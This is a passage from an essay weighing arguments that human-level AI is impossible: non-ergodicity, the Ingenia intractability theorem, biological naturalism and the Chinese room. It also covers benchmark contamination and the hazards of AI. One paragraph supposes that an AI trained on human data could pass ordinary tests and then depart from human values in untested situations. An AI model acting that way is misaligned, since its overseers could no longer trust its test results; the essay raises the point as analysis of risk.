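For example, a bag could hold two coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both sides. If many people each draw a coin from such a bag and toss it forever, about half of all the tosses are heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails. The process is non-ergodic, and watching one person's tosses would give a badly mistaken idea of the rest.

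Landgrebe and Smith take their own example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from £100 to £150 and then to £90, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected value of an initial £100 is about £13,000, but the typical player has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes produce the high average.

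A player can do better by staking only part of their wealth. If they stake a fraction *q*, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5*q* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 0.4*q*. The typical growth factor is the square root of the product of these two numbers.

| Share staked each round | After a win | After a loss | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | × 1.5 | × 0.6 | 5% | −5.1% |
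| Half | × 1.25 | × 0.8 | 2.5% | 0% |
| A quarter | × 1.125 | × 0.9 | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| A tenth | × 1.05 | × 0.96 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Betting a quarter of one's wealth each round gives the best long-run growth, turning £100 into about £186 for a typical player after 100 rounds. Wealth is still non-ergodic, because the average player's results still differ from the typical player's, but a pocket calculator can carry out the strategy. A program could even learn it from a single player's results, since the odds and the multipliers are the same in every round.

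Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this sort of reply. They say that the gamble has a regular underlying pattern and that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Stock markets do indeed lack fixed odds. But a computer can handle the gamble, which is non-ergodic, so non-ergodicity alone is not the obstacle. They therefore have to rely on the stronger claim that human life lacks patterns stable enough for a machine to learn and use.

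### Why past data might mislead

A learning system reduces its average error on a set of training examples. According to statistical theory, its error should be similarly low on new cases if they come from the same fixed probability distribution as the training examples. If the new cases differ from the training examples, low error in training does not guarantee low error in use. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human intelligence and its surroundings always produce such differences, and that nobody can therefore collect an adequate sample.

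Developers know this problem well, but it is different from non-ergodicity. A system trained only on photographs taken in July might fail in January, even though the seasons repeat regularly. Collecting photographs from the whole year would fix this. In the gamble, by contrast, wealth is non-ergodic but the rules never change, so past rounds are a good guide to future ones.

The lack of a guarantee also leaves open how well a system will do. A doctor trained in one country has no mathematical guarantee of success in another, but much of what they learned still applies. Researchers have to test how far a machine's learning carries over to new situations.

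### What networks and simulations could do in principle

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments for human-level AI. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. They showed that a network with one layer of neurons between its inputs and outputs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, if it has enough neurons. Later versions allow each neuron to apply any continuous function that is not a polynomial to its total input. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, it seems that some network could reproduce it.

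The universal approximation theorem has three limits. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It covers only inputs within a bounded region. And it applies only if there is a fixed function to approximate. A network that approximates *x*² between 0 and 1 by joining ten straight lines illustrates the second limit. Its error in that range is never more than 0.0025, but if the last line continues beyond it, the network's output at *x* = 10 is 18.1 instead of 100.

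These limits are real, and the theorem does not show that anyone can build human-level AI. The third is less serious than it looks. Someone may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but their answer may still be a fixed function of everything that has happened so far, rather than of the question alone. Chatbots similarly take the whole preceding conversation as input, although no record of a person's past could be complete.

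The other theoretical argument is that, by Deutsch's principle, a universal computer could simulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture and that modern physics supplies only incomplete models of nature. Their main objection is that a simulation needs the brain's equations and its starting state. That would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history and would not predict an open environment.

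The first objection is fair. The second would be decisive if a simulation had to start from the exact state of every particle. But real brains are noisy, so a simulation could presumably leave out most of that detail, though nobody yet knows how much. The third objection relies on a higher standard than intelligence requires, since people cannot predict an open environment either.

### What kind of impossibility

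In these replies Landgrebe and Smith accept that a complex system might be computable if people knew its equations. They are materialists and do not claim that the mind is exempt from the laws of physics. Landgrebe told Dormehl that with perfect knowledge of how every molecule in the brain works, people "could probably replicate it" on a computer, but he thinks they will never have that knowledge. Their version of the superiority premise is therefore mainly a claim about what human beings can find out.

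It is hard to see how mathematics alone could prove such a claim. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates the thesis that no known mathematical method can model complex systems well enough from the thesis that no possible method could. He says the book asserts the second thesis but supports only the first. The book uses the proof about the halting problem as its example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in it for the second thesis.

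Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more important than the invention of calculus. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no such revolution is possible. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton might have said the same about calculus, and that an expert's pessimism does not prove such a revolution impossible.

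Landgrebe and Smith later attributed the limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they think are almost certainly biological. This offers a possible explanation for the limit, but it makes the word "never" harder to defend, because brains differ and evolve. Mathematicians also now have help from AI systems that can do research-level mathematics, so people and machines together may be able to model things that unaided people cannot.

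### Whether AI has to model a brain

Even if nobody ever has an adequate model of the brain, that would rule out human-level AI only if such AI required one. Rapaport denies that it does, and illustrates the point with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. Rapaport distinguishes a system that reproduces the brain's internal steps from one that produces similar results in another way, and says that most AI researchers want only the second. People also differ widely in intelligence, so a human-level AI would only have to fall within the human range, not match one particular brain.

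Simon also points out that meteorologists can model how hurricanes generally behave, even if they can't predict exactly where and when a given hurricane will reach land. Similarly, an AI could have human-level intelligence without being an accurate copy of any particular person. Accurate copying matters to people who hope to survive death by uploading their minds to a computer, but it doesn't matter for the danger from AI.

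Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never demanded a perfect emulation. Their example is a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food and deals with it at once, without trial and error. They say nobody understands how the parrot does this, so nobody could emulate it "at any level of exactness". They also hold that engineers can build a device to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how the device will behave.

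But evolution produced the parrot without a mathematical model, so intelligence does not require a designer who understands it. Engineers also build things they cannot fully model. In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith say that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car by friction, and that machines need a testing scheme, which does not have to be mathematical. They quote Landgrebe's comments on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He considers it a great achievement, but describes designing deep neural networks as "like alchemy" because engineers try different data and architectures until something works. If trial and error can produce a successful system without a theory of why it works, the lack of a theory of intelligence does not show that AI is impossible.

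A trained network is a mathematical object, and Landgrebe and Smith insist that it remains a logic system however complicated it is. They allow that such systems can imitate some of the output of complex systems. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) thinks computers can do more than imitate. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that, like Rule 110, follows simple rules but behaves in complicated ways. In his earlier review, he writes that training a neural network also has some features of a complex system, since its parameters keep changing and it can get stuck in one region of possible solutions. Whether that makes the network complex in the book's sense is partly a dispute about a definition, and the danger depends more on how the system behaves than on how it is classified.

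### Emulating a fly's brain

Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about modelling apply most directly to brain emulation, one possible route to AI. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a computer can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives some support to this pessimism, noting that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a roundworm with only 302 neurons but still could not model the worm's behaviour.

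Research on the fruit fly has since shown that a map of connections can reveal a lot. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* a computer model of the adult fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections mapped from microscope images of a real brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge they produce, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model uses the number of connections between neurons and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, but leaves out the chemistry inside each cell.

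When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of the fly brain, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and help to start feeding. The team checked predictions of this kind in living flies by using light to switch on particular neurons. The model also identified a circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

This emulation is partial. The model does not learn, it leaves out many of the chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour, and the two circuits it reproduces account for only a small part of what a fly does. The result still counts against the idea that researchers must understand every molecule before a model can reproduce any behaviour. It does not show whether the same approach will work for a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, more than half a million times as many as the model, and which nobody has mapped in comparable detail.

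### How people cope with new situations

Landgrebe and Smith think the brain can do something that mathematical models cannot. They write that it can respond suitably to a non-ergodic process "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Since they also hold that the brain is a physical system, they need to explain how it does this and why no artificial learner could.

People come to new situations prepared. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and an adult has spent decades learning about objects, people and language. Someone who has never seen a particular kind of handle can usually open the door because they have used other handles. A machine could handle new cases in the same way if it learned the right general lessons from its training, which would take the place of evolution and childhood.

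People's success is also limited. Simon asks whether anyone really copes with hurricanes or stock-market crashes. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the whole system, people do not cope, and an AI could equal them without coping either. If coping means getting by with incomplete models, people do cope, but computers can use incomplete models too. Computer forecasts are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

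Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon attacked was flawed, but said it was his, not theirs. They recommended giving up the view that the brain is some sort of computer. Giving it up would explain why the brain need not work by computing models, but not why a computer could not reach equally good decisions by other means. Rapaport adds that people have to ignore most of what is going on around them to act at all. Incomplete models may therefore be part of how intelligence works.

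### Benchmarks and unfamiliar tests

Developers often cite rising scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, as evidence of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, on which leading systems reportedly scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that one strong model could not reliably solve, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

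These two faults distort scores in opposite directions, since seeing the answers beforehand raises a system's score, while some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it doesn't reliably show how capable the systems are. Landgrebe and Smith also cite scores of about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, when it was released, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. They acknowledge that some of that gap reflects longer and more difficult tasks.

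Researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. When they hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise a score by luck alone. If twenty equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would on average be about 19 points above the mean. These problems fit Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

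The remedy is to test systems on problems they have not seen. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from new, constantly changing material will show that machines cannot cope with what is missing from their training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is close to such a test. It places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading AI systems scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

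The 62.7% came from the Foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test, which allows a fair comparison between systems. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. Some of the rise may have come from developers training their models on similar games after the test became known. The environments are also much simpler than a workplace or a playground, and each has rules that a computer can run. The Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. But the scored environments were not public, so the systems could not have memorised the answers. A rise from almost nothing to well over half in six months is strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot deal with unfamiliar situations at all.

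Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They admit that flaws in particular benchmarks cannot prove this. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 could not refute it either, since they can always point to more open-ended situations. But as machines learn to handle more of those situations, the thesis becomes less useful for predicting what machines will be able to do.

### Why Landgrebe and Smith see nothing to fear

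In the second part of their case for "AI without fear", Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never have a will because a will, like consciousness, is impossible to model mathematically. Smith told Dormehl that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will there is nothing to fear. He allowed that people can still fear machines as they fear guns, because of what other people may do with them. When Simon suggested that artificial systems might outdo people at tasks that involve seeking power, Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will.

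A machine without a will may be unable to seek power in the full human sense, but it could cause harm without doing so. A chess program has no will in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, yet it takes control of the board and defeats its opponent's plans. The warnings about AI concern systems that act effectively towards harmful goals, whether or not they want anything as people do. To answer these warnings, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines without a will cannot act in this way.

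Several reviewers accept some of the book's case but not its comforting conclusion. Fjelland agrees that computers will not acquire general intelligence, but says this does not settle whether machines will rule the world, because technology may weaken human abilities as people come to depend on it. Rapaport remarks that an AI could fail to understand a pun and still rule the world. Simon praises the book's arguments but ends his review by saying that he is still afraid.

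Astral Codex Ten suggests that the argument may even be a reason to think AI is more dangerous. People often build things they do not understand. If intelligent systems are too complex to model mathematically, people might still create one by training it, and then be unable to prove that it will behave safely. The limits on mathematical modelling would then be a greater obstacle to making AI safe than to building dangerous AI.

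## The claim that human-like cognition cannot be learned from data

Most AI developers now train programs on examples instead of trying to write down how intelligence works, so Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can model the mind has less force against them. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, in which case some program would behave as people do. But they claim to have proved that finding such a program from examples of human behaviour is intractable, and conclude that human-level AI is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Showing that brains are no more powerful than computers therefore does not answer their argument. Their proof applies to a very general learning problem, but they have not shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

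### NP-hardness

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some program can solve it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². A method that needs 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. The table compares *n*² and 2ⁿ steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
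|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware makes little difference to the last column. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could only handle an *n* about ten larger, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but finding the solution may take a lot of trial and error. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Quanta Magazine (2023) explains that if the two classes are the same, there would be fast methods for solving enormous sudokus, breaking the best encryption and finding mathematical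 proofs.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would make NP-hard problems intractable, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that methods using random numbers cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time either.

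### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia can collect examples, free of errors and irrelevant details, that pair a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and knows that a suitable program exists.

A string of *n* binary digits describes each situation *s*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that people might display in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length *K*, such that

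Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by choosing a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin can be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of success meets the same condition.

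Suppose there are ten possible behaviours and people might display two of them. A random choice is then right 20% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*, the program needs to be right only 21% of the time, and the method that produces it could fail in 99 runs out of 100. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the task this easy. They argue that if even Ingenia's problem is intractable, real developers with messy data must face a harder one.

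### The Ingenia theorem

The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a maximum program length *k* and a set of samples, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* binary digits and a single digit *y*. The input is guaranteed to satisfy one of the following conditions.

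- Some efficient program of length *k* or less always computes *y* correctly from *x*.
- No program of length *k* or less is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*ᶜ), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

If *c* is one-half, a program in the second situation could beat chance by at most about 0.001 when *n* is 100, and by at most 1/2¹⁰⁰ when *n* is 10,000. The task is to decide which situation holds. This is hard because data that follow a hidden rule can look random to anyone who does not know the rule, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with *k*. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

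The reduction has six steps.

1. Suppose that a learning method L solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each *x* as a situation, each *y* as a person's behaviour in it, and *k* as the maximum length of the program.
3. Run L on the samples to get a program, and test that program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
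5. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly have produced a program that clearly beats chance. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can clearly beat chance. The best score therefore reveals which statement is true.
6. All this takes only polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So L cannot exist.

The repetition in step 4 makes up for L's unreliability. If each run has a 1% chance of success, for example, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%.

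Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which can seem human-like but is not. They extend this to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, because anyone who could quickly build and combine those abilities could quickly build a complete human-like system. They say the impressive performance of current systems is consistent with the theorem, since rigorous tests reveal large differences from human behaviour.

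Yet the theorem's standard is so low that current systems seem to exceed it. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible replies of 20 characters, and nearly all are gibberish. A chatbot that gave a humanlike reply only once in a hundred attempts would still far outperform random choice, and real chatbots do much better than that. A supporter could correctly answer that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success in short conversations does not refute it. But this also means that the theorem does not specify how complex a situation has to be before the difficulty matters.

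### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails because it uses the same symbol for two different things. The symbol first stands for a distribution of data that describes how people behave. It is then used for the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which need not resemble anything people do. A method that learned well from human behaviour might fail on those samples, in which case step 5 would not follow and there would be no contradiction.

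The proof does work if L has to learn from any data that a program can generate in polynomial time, and the paper's appendix requires L to succeed "regardless of the distribution". Under that requirement, the theorem is that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce. Computer scientists have known this in general terms since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984, and it does not settle whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

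Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would work the same way if "recognising ImageNet pictures" replaced "behaving like a person", so it would imply that this task is intractable too. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. In case someone insists that the networks succeeded at an intractable task, Guerzhoy adds a plainly easy one, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a fixed value. A program can do this by adding up the brightness of the pixels, but the argument would apply to it just as well.

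The same mistake undermines the claim that real developers must face a harder problem than Ingenia. Ingenia has perfect data, which makes the task easier than theirs, but must also handle every possible kind of data, which may make it much harder.

Van Rooij and colleagues do limit the data to what a program can generate in polynomial time, and Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has also pointed this out online. Guerzhoy replies that the limit still allows data no person would produce, such as ungrammatical strings. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, published a version of his critique in 2026 as *Barriers to complexity-theoretic proofs that achieving AGI using machine learning is intractable*. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, but its main text does not address Guerzhoy's objection.

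### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which Van Rooij and colleagues describe only informally, as what people might do in a given situation. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable sequences of moves. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is nevertheless close enough to arbitrary for the theorem to apply.

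Another possible repair to the argument relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. If they can follow any algorithm, some of their behaviour might be as hard to predict as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can use pencil and paper, but then the written steps could become part of the training data and make learning easier. If the data left out both the steps and a secret key, no machine could predict a message that someone had encrypted with the key. No other person could either, so this failure would not show that the machine lacked a human ability.

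The proof would also have to account for a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions built into it about which patterns are likely. Without such assumptions, a learner can't use past examples to predict new ones. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 situations. If a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for 1,000 of them, there are still more than 16 million possible combinations of answers for the other 24. If all those combinations are equally likely, every learning method will get half the remaining answers right on average. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

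The world is not like that, and a bias that suits it can make learning feasible. The network that mastered ImageNet looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because a dog's ear looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Nobody has proved that a bias suited to human-level AI exists, or that people would find it. Guerzhoy concludes that the question is open, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

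### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP are different, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. For example, the truth table for the formula "A₁ and A₂ and … and A₁₀₀" has too many rows to list, but it is easy to see that the formula is true only when all hundred parts are. Whole families of instances can also be easy. Deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but it is tractable if each condition offers only two alternatives, such as "A or B". Ruling out one alternative then forces the other, and a program can follow the consequences from condition to condition.

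Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that hard cases exist, but to show that learning human behaviour is intractable, they would also have to show that it is one of them. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online forum post, goes too far in denying that complexity theory has any practical implications for the limits of AI, on the grounds that most of the theory's results concern fully general solutions. Encryption is useful because its designers can reliably produce hard cases, and a learner that often met such cases would struggle.

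Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances in computing have delivered most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken. Human behaviour is probably more like the problems computers have learned to handle than like a code. People learn to understand one another from limited experience, which would be impossible if behaviour looked random to anyone without a secret key. Their success shows that the patterns can be learned with the right bias, but it does not prove that a machine could learn them as easily, because people have the advantage of similar brains.

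### What evolution achieved

If producing a human-level mind is intractable, it is puzzling that human minds exist. Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that since evolution produced such minds without foresight, people should be able to produce them too.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that the mind is physical and that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. Since a physical process on Earth did produce it, they must accept that either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks doubting that P and NP differ would be more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence. A simpler response is to deny that evolution faced an intractable problem, because NP-hardness is about solving every instance of a problem at every size, and evolution only had to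 produce some intelligent animals on one planet.

A rough calculation supports this answer. If 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth and each tried a different program, together they could have covered every program of up to about 130 binary digits. The human genome contains about six billion digits, so evolution cannot have found the brain by trying possibilities blindly. Natural selection kept small improvements and built on them, which works only if similar designs tend to perform similarly. The problem therefore had structure that a search could use, and engineers may be able to use it too.

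Evolution may have produced human intelligence through extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, any creatures able to wonder about it will live on such a planet, so our existence is only weak evidence that intelligence arises easily. However, some ability to solve new problems evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses, which suggests luck is not the whole explanation. None of those animals has human language, so the last step to human intelligence could still have been very improbable.

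In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, Van Rooij and Guest write that AI systems cannot have general human abilities because engineers build them in hours, months or years, not in millennia or eons. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that engineers can repeat evolution's work quickly, but evolution did not have the benefit of human designs, computers or a vast written record of what people think and do. Van Rooij and Guest also say that the sun will die before people create human-level AI. The sun should last about another five billion years, and evolution took roughly four billion to get from the first cells to people. Their claim would mean that engineers need longer than natural selection did, which the theorem gives no reason to believe.

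They could also object that evolution never solved Ingenia's problem, because natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not resemblance to samples of human behaviour. That is true, but engineers are not limited to Ingenia's problem either. They can reward a program for winning a game or completing a proof, even if a person would have done it differently.

### Decoys and danger

Van Rooij and colleagues do not offer their theorem as a reason to think AI is safe. They criticise companies that present human-level AI as inevitable, and researchers who mistake AI systems for models of the human mind. The harms they mention are already happening or, in their view, coming soon, and include poorly paid hidden labour and the replacement of workers. In the 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest add environmental damage and discrimination. Radboud University quotes Guest's warning that relying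 on AI for theoretical work could leave future scientists without the skills to do it. The main arguments of the 2024 paper and the 2026 article are not about whether a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

Even if the proof were sound, it would not show that the danger from AI is remote, because it would establish only that learning cannot produce AI that behaves like people. Chess programs beat every human player, often with moves that no person would choose. Those moves count as failures under the AI-by-Learning standard, which requires a program to do what a person might do. A system could fail that standard across most of science, business and war because it was better than people in those fields. If today's systems are decoys, their differences from people do not by themselves limit what they can do.

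Refuting the claim that human-level AI is inevitable would not answer the warnings about its dangers either. Someone who warns of a catastrophe needs only a serious chance that some method of building such AI will work, whereas a developer who promises success needs a method that will. A theorem about the worst case does not provide a way to estimate that chance.

If learning human behaviour were intractable, one part of the case for catastrophe would be stronger. Developers rely heavily on examples of human behaviour and judgement to teach AI systems what people want. If no feasible amount of data could teach a system to act as people would, it might not teach the system to care about what people care about either. The system could pass ordinary tests and then depart from human values in untested situations. It might still be very capable in those situations if its other abilities did not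 depend on imitating people.

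## The claim that minds need living tissue

The arguments so far are all attempts to identify something a computer cannot do. In his best-known argument, Searle grants that a computer could hold a conversation as well as a person can. He held that it would still understand nothing, because understanding comes from the physical workings of the brain, which a program cannot supply. Others have since argued that consciousness requires a living body. If they are right, that matters a great deal for how people should treat machines, but it hardly limits what machines can do.

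Someone who says that a machine could never have a mind may be denying any of these claims:

- A machine could behave as a person does.
- A machine could understand, so that its words meant something to it.
- A machine could be conscious, so that, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there was something it is like to be that machine.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system does, from consciousness, which is about what it experiences. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger but can do very little about it, while a chess program can beat a grandmaster and presumably feels nothing.

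### One function, many materials

Substrate independence, the claim that mental capacities depend on organisation and not on material, goes back to Putnam's work in the 1960s. Some philosophers at the time held that pain is a particular state of the human brain. Putnam objected that an octopus has a very different brain and can presumably still be in pain. He proposed to define pain by its role, as a state that injury causes and that causes distress and attempts to escape. On this definition, any creature with such a state is in pain, whatever its body is made of. Philosophers call this view functionalism, and they use the term multiple realisability for the idea that the same mental state can occur in different materials.

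Computers are a clear example of how different hardware can perform the same function. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, describes how the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360, a range of computers announced in 1964. By 1971 they had produced their first machines. The circuits were often very different from IBM's, and one model combined several features that no single IBM model had, but the machines could run IBM's programs. In this sense, a copy is functionally equivalent to the original if every program that runs on the original also runs on the copy and gives the same output for the same input.

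Much of the dispute about machine minds is over whether a mind is more like a program, which can run on many kinds of hardware, or more like porcelain, which depends on particular materials. Porcelain needs certain material properties, such as being white and letting light through, and very few recipes produce them. European potters spent generations trying to imitate Chinese porcelain, and they made true porcelain only in 1708.

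Guest and colleagues accuse many neuroscientists of treating the mind both as a program and as something that, like porcelain, can sensibly be identified by comparing properties. These neuroscientists say that the mind is a kind of computation, but when activity in an artificial network correlates with activity in a brain, they take this as a sign that the two work in the same way. Comparing properties is a poor test for programs. Two identical laptops show unrelated images if their owners are doing different things, while a laptop and a single-board computer can play the same film. A correlation might still be weak evidence if rival models fitted the brain less well. But if the mind is a program, how closely a machine resembles a brain does not prove whether it has a mind.

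Substrate independence does not mean that any material will do. A neural network built out of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to support thought. Some processes involve a particular material by definition, as digestion involves food. Searle argued that simulating a mind on a computer doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, accepts that simulated rain does not make anything wet but observes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Similarly, a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated chess player wins real games. The question is whether simulating a mind would produce real understanding and consciousness, as simulating a calculation produces a real answer, or only a model of them, as with rain.

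### The Chinese room

In an argument published in 1980, Searle imagined himself alone in a room while people outside pushed notes in Chinese under the door. He knew no Chinese, but he had a book of instructions in English that told him which characters to write in response to which others, based only on their shapes. The book was a computer program for conversation, and it was so good that the people outside took him for a Chinese speaker.

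1. Searle carries out the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
3. So running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on the details of the program, so he thought its conclusion applied to every program. He later applied it to consciousness too.

John Searle believed that machines can think, since he considered people to be machines. He allowed that an artificial machine might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. His view, which he called biological naturalism, was that the brain produces understanding through its physics and chemistry, and that a program describes a process without having the powers of the thing it describes. But he never identified the brain's powers, so engineers who accepted his argument would not know what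 a machine needs besides a program.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the book and the notes. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

Searle answered that he could memorize the whole book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still would not understand a word.

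A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head would now contain two systems. If a friend asked him in English about his favourite food, he might say steak. If she asked in Chinese, he might write the name of a dish he had never heard of, without understanding her question or the answer. His sincere report that he understands no Chinese would therefore be little evidence about whether the system answering in Chinese understands it.

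This reply shows that Searle's own ignorance does not by itself establish his conclusion about the program, but it does not show that the system understands anything. Also, few people have reliable intuitions about what a process as large as the one in the story could or could not understand. If the program took 200 billion arithmetic steps to produce each word, Searle would need more than 6,000 years per word at one step a second.

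In Searle's story, the answers are perfect, so neither side of this dispute has to take a position on what computers can do. In 1950, Turing had already separated consciousness from the question of whether machines think. He agreed that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but he did not think people had to solve that mystery before answering the question.

### The argument from energy

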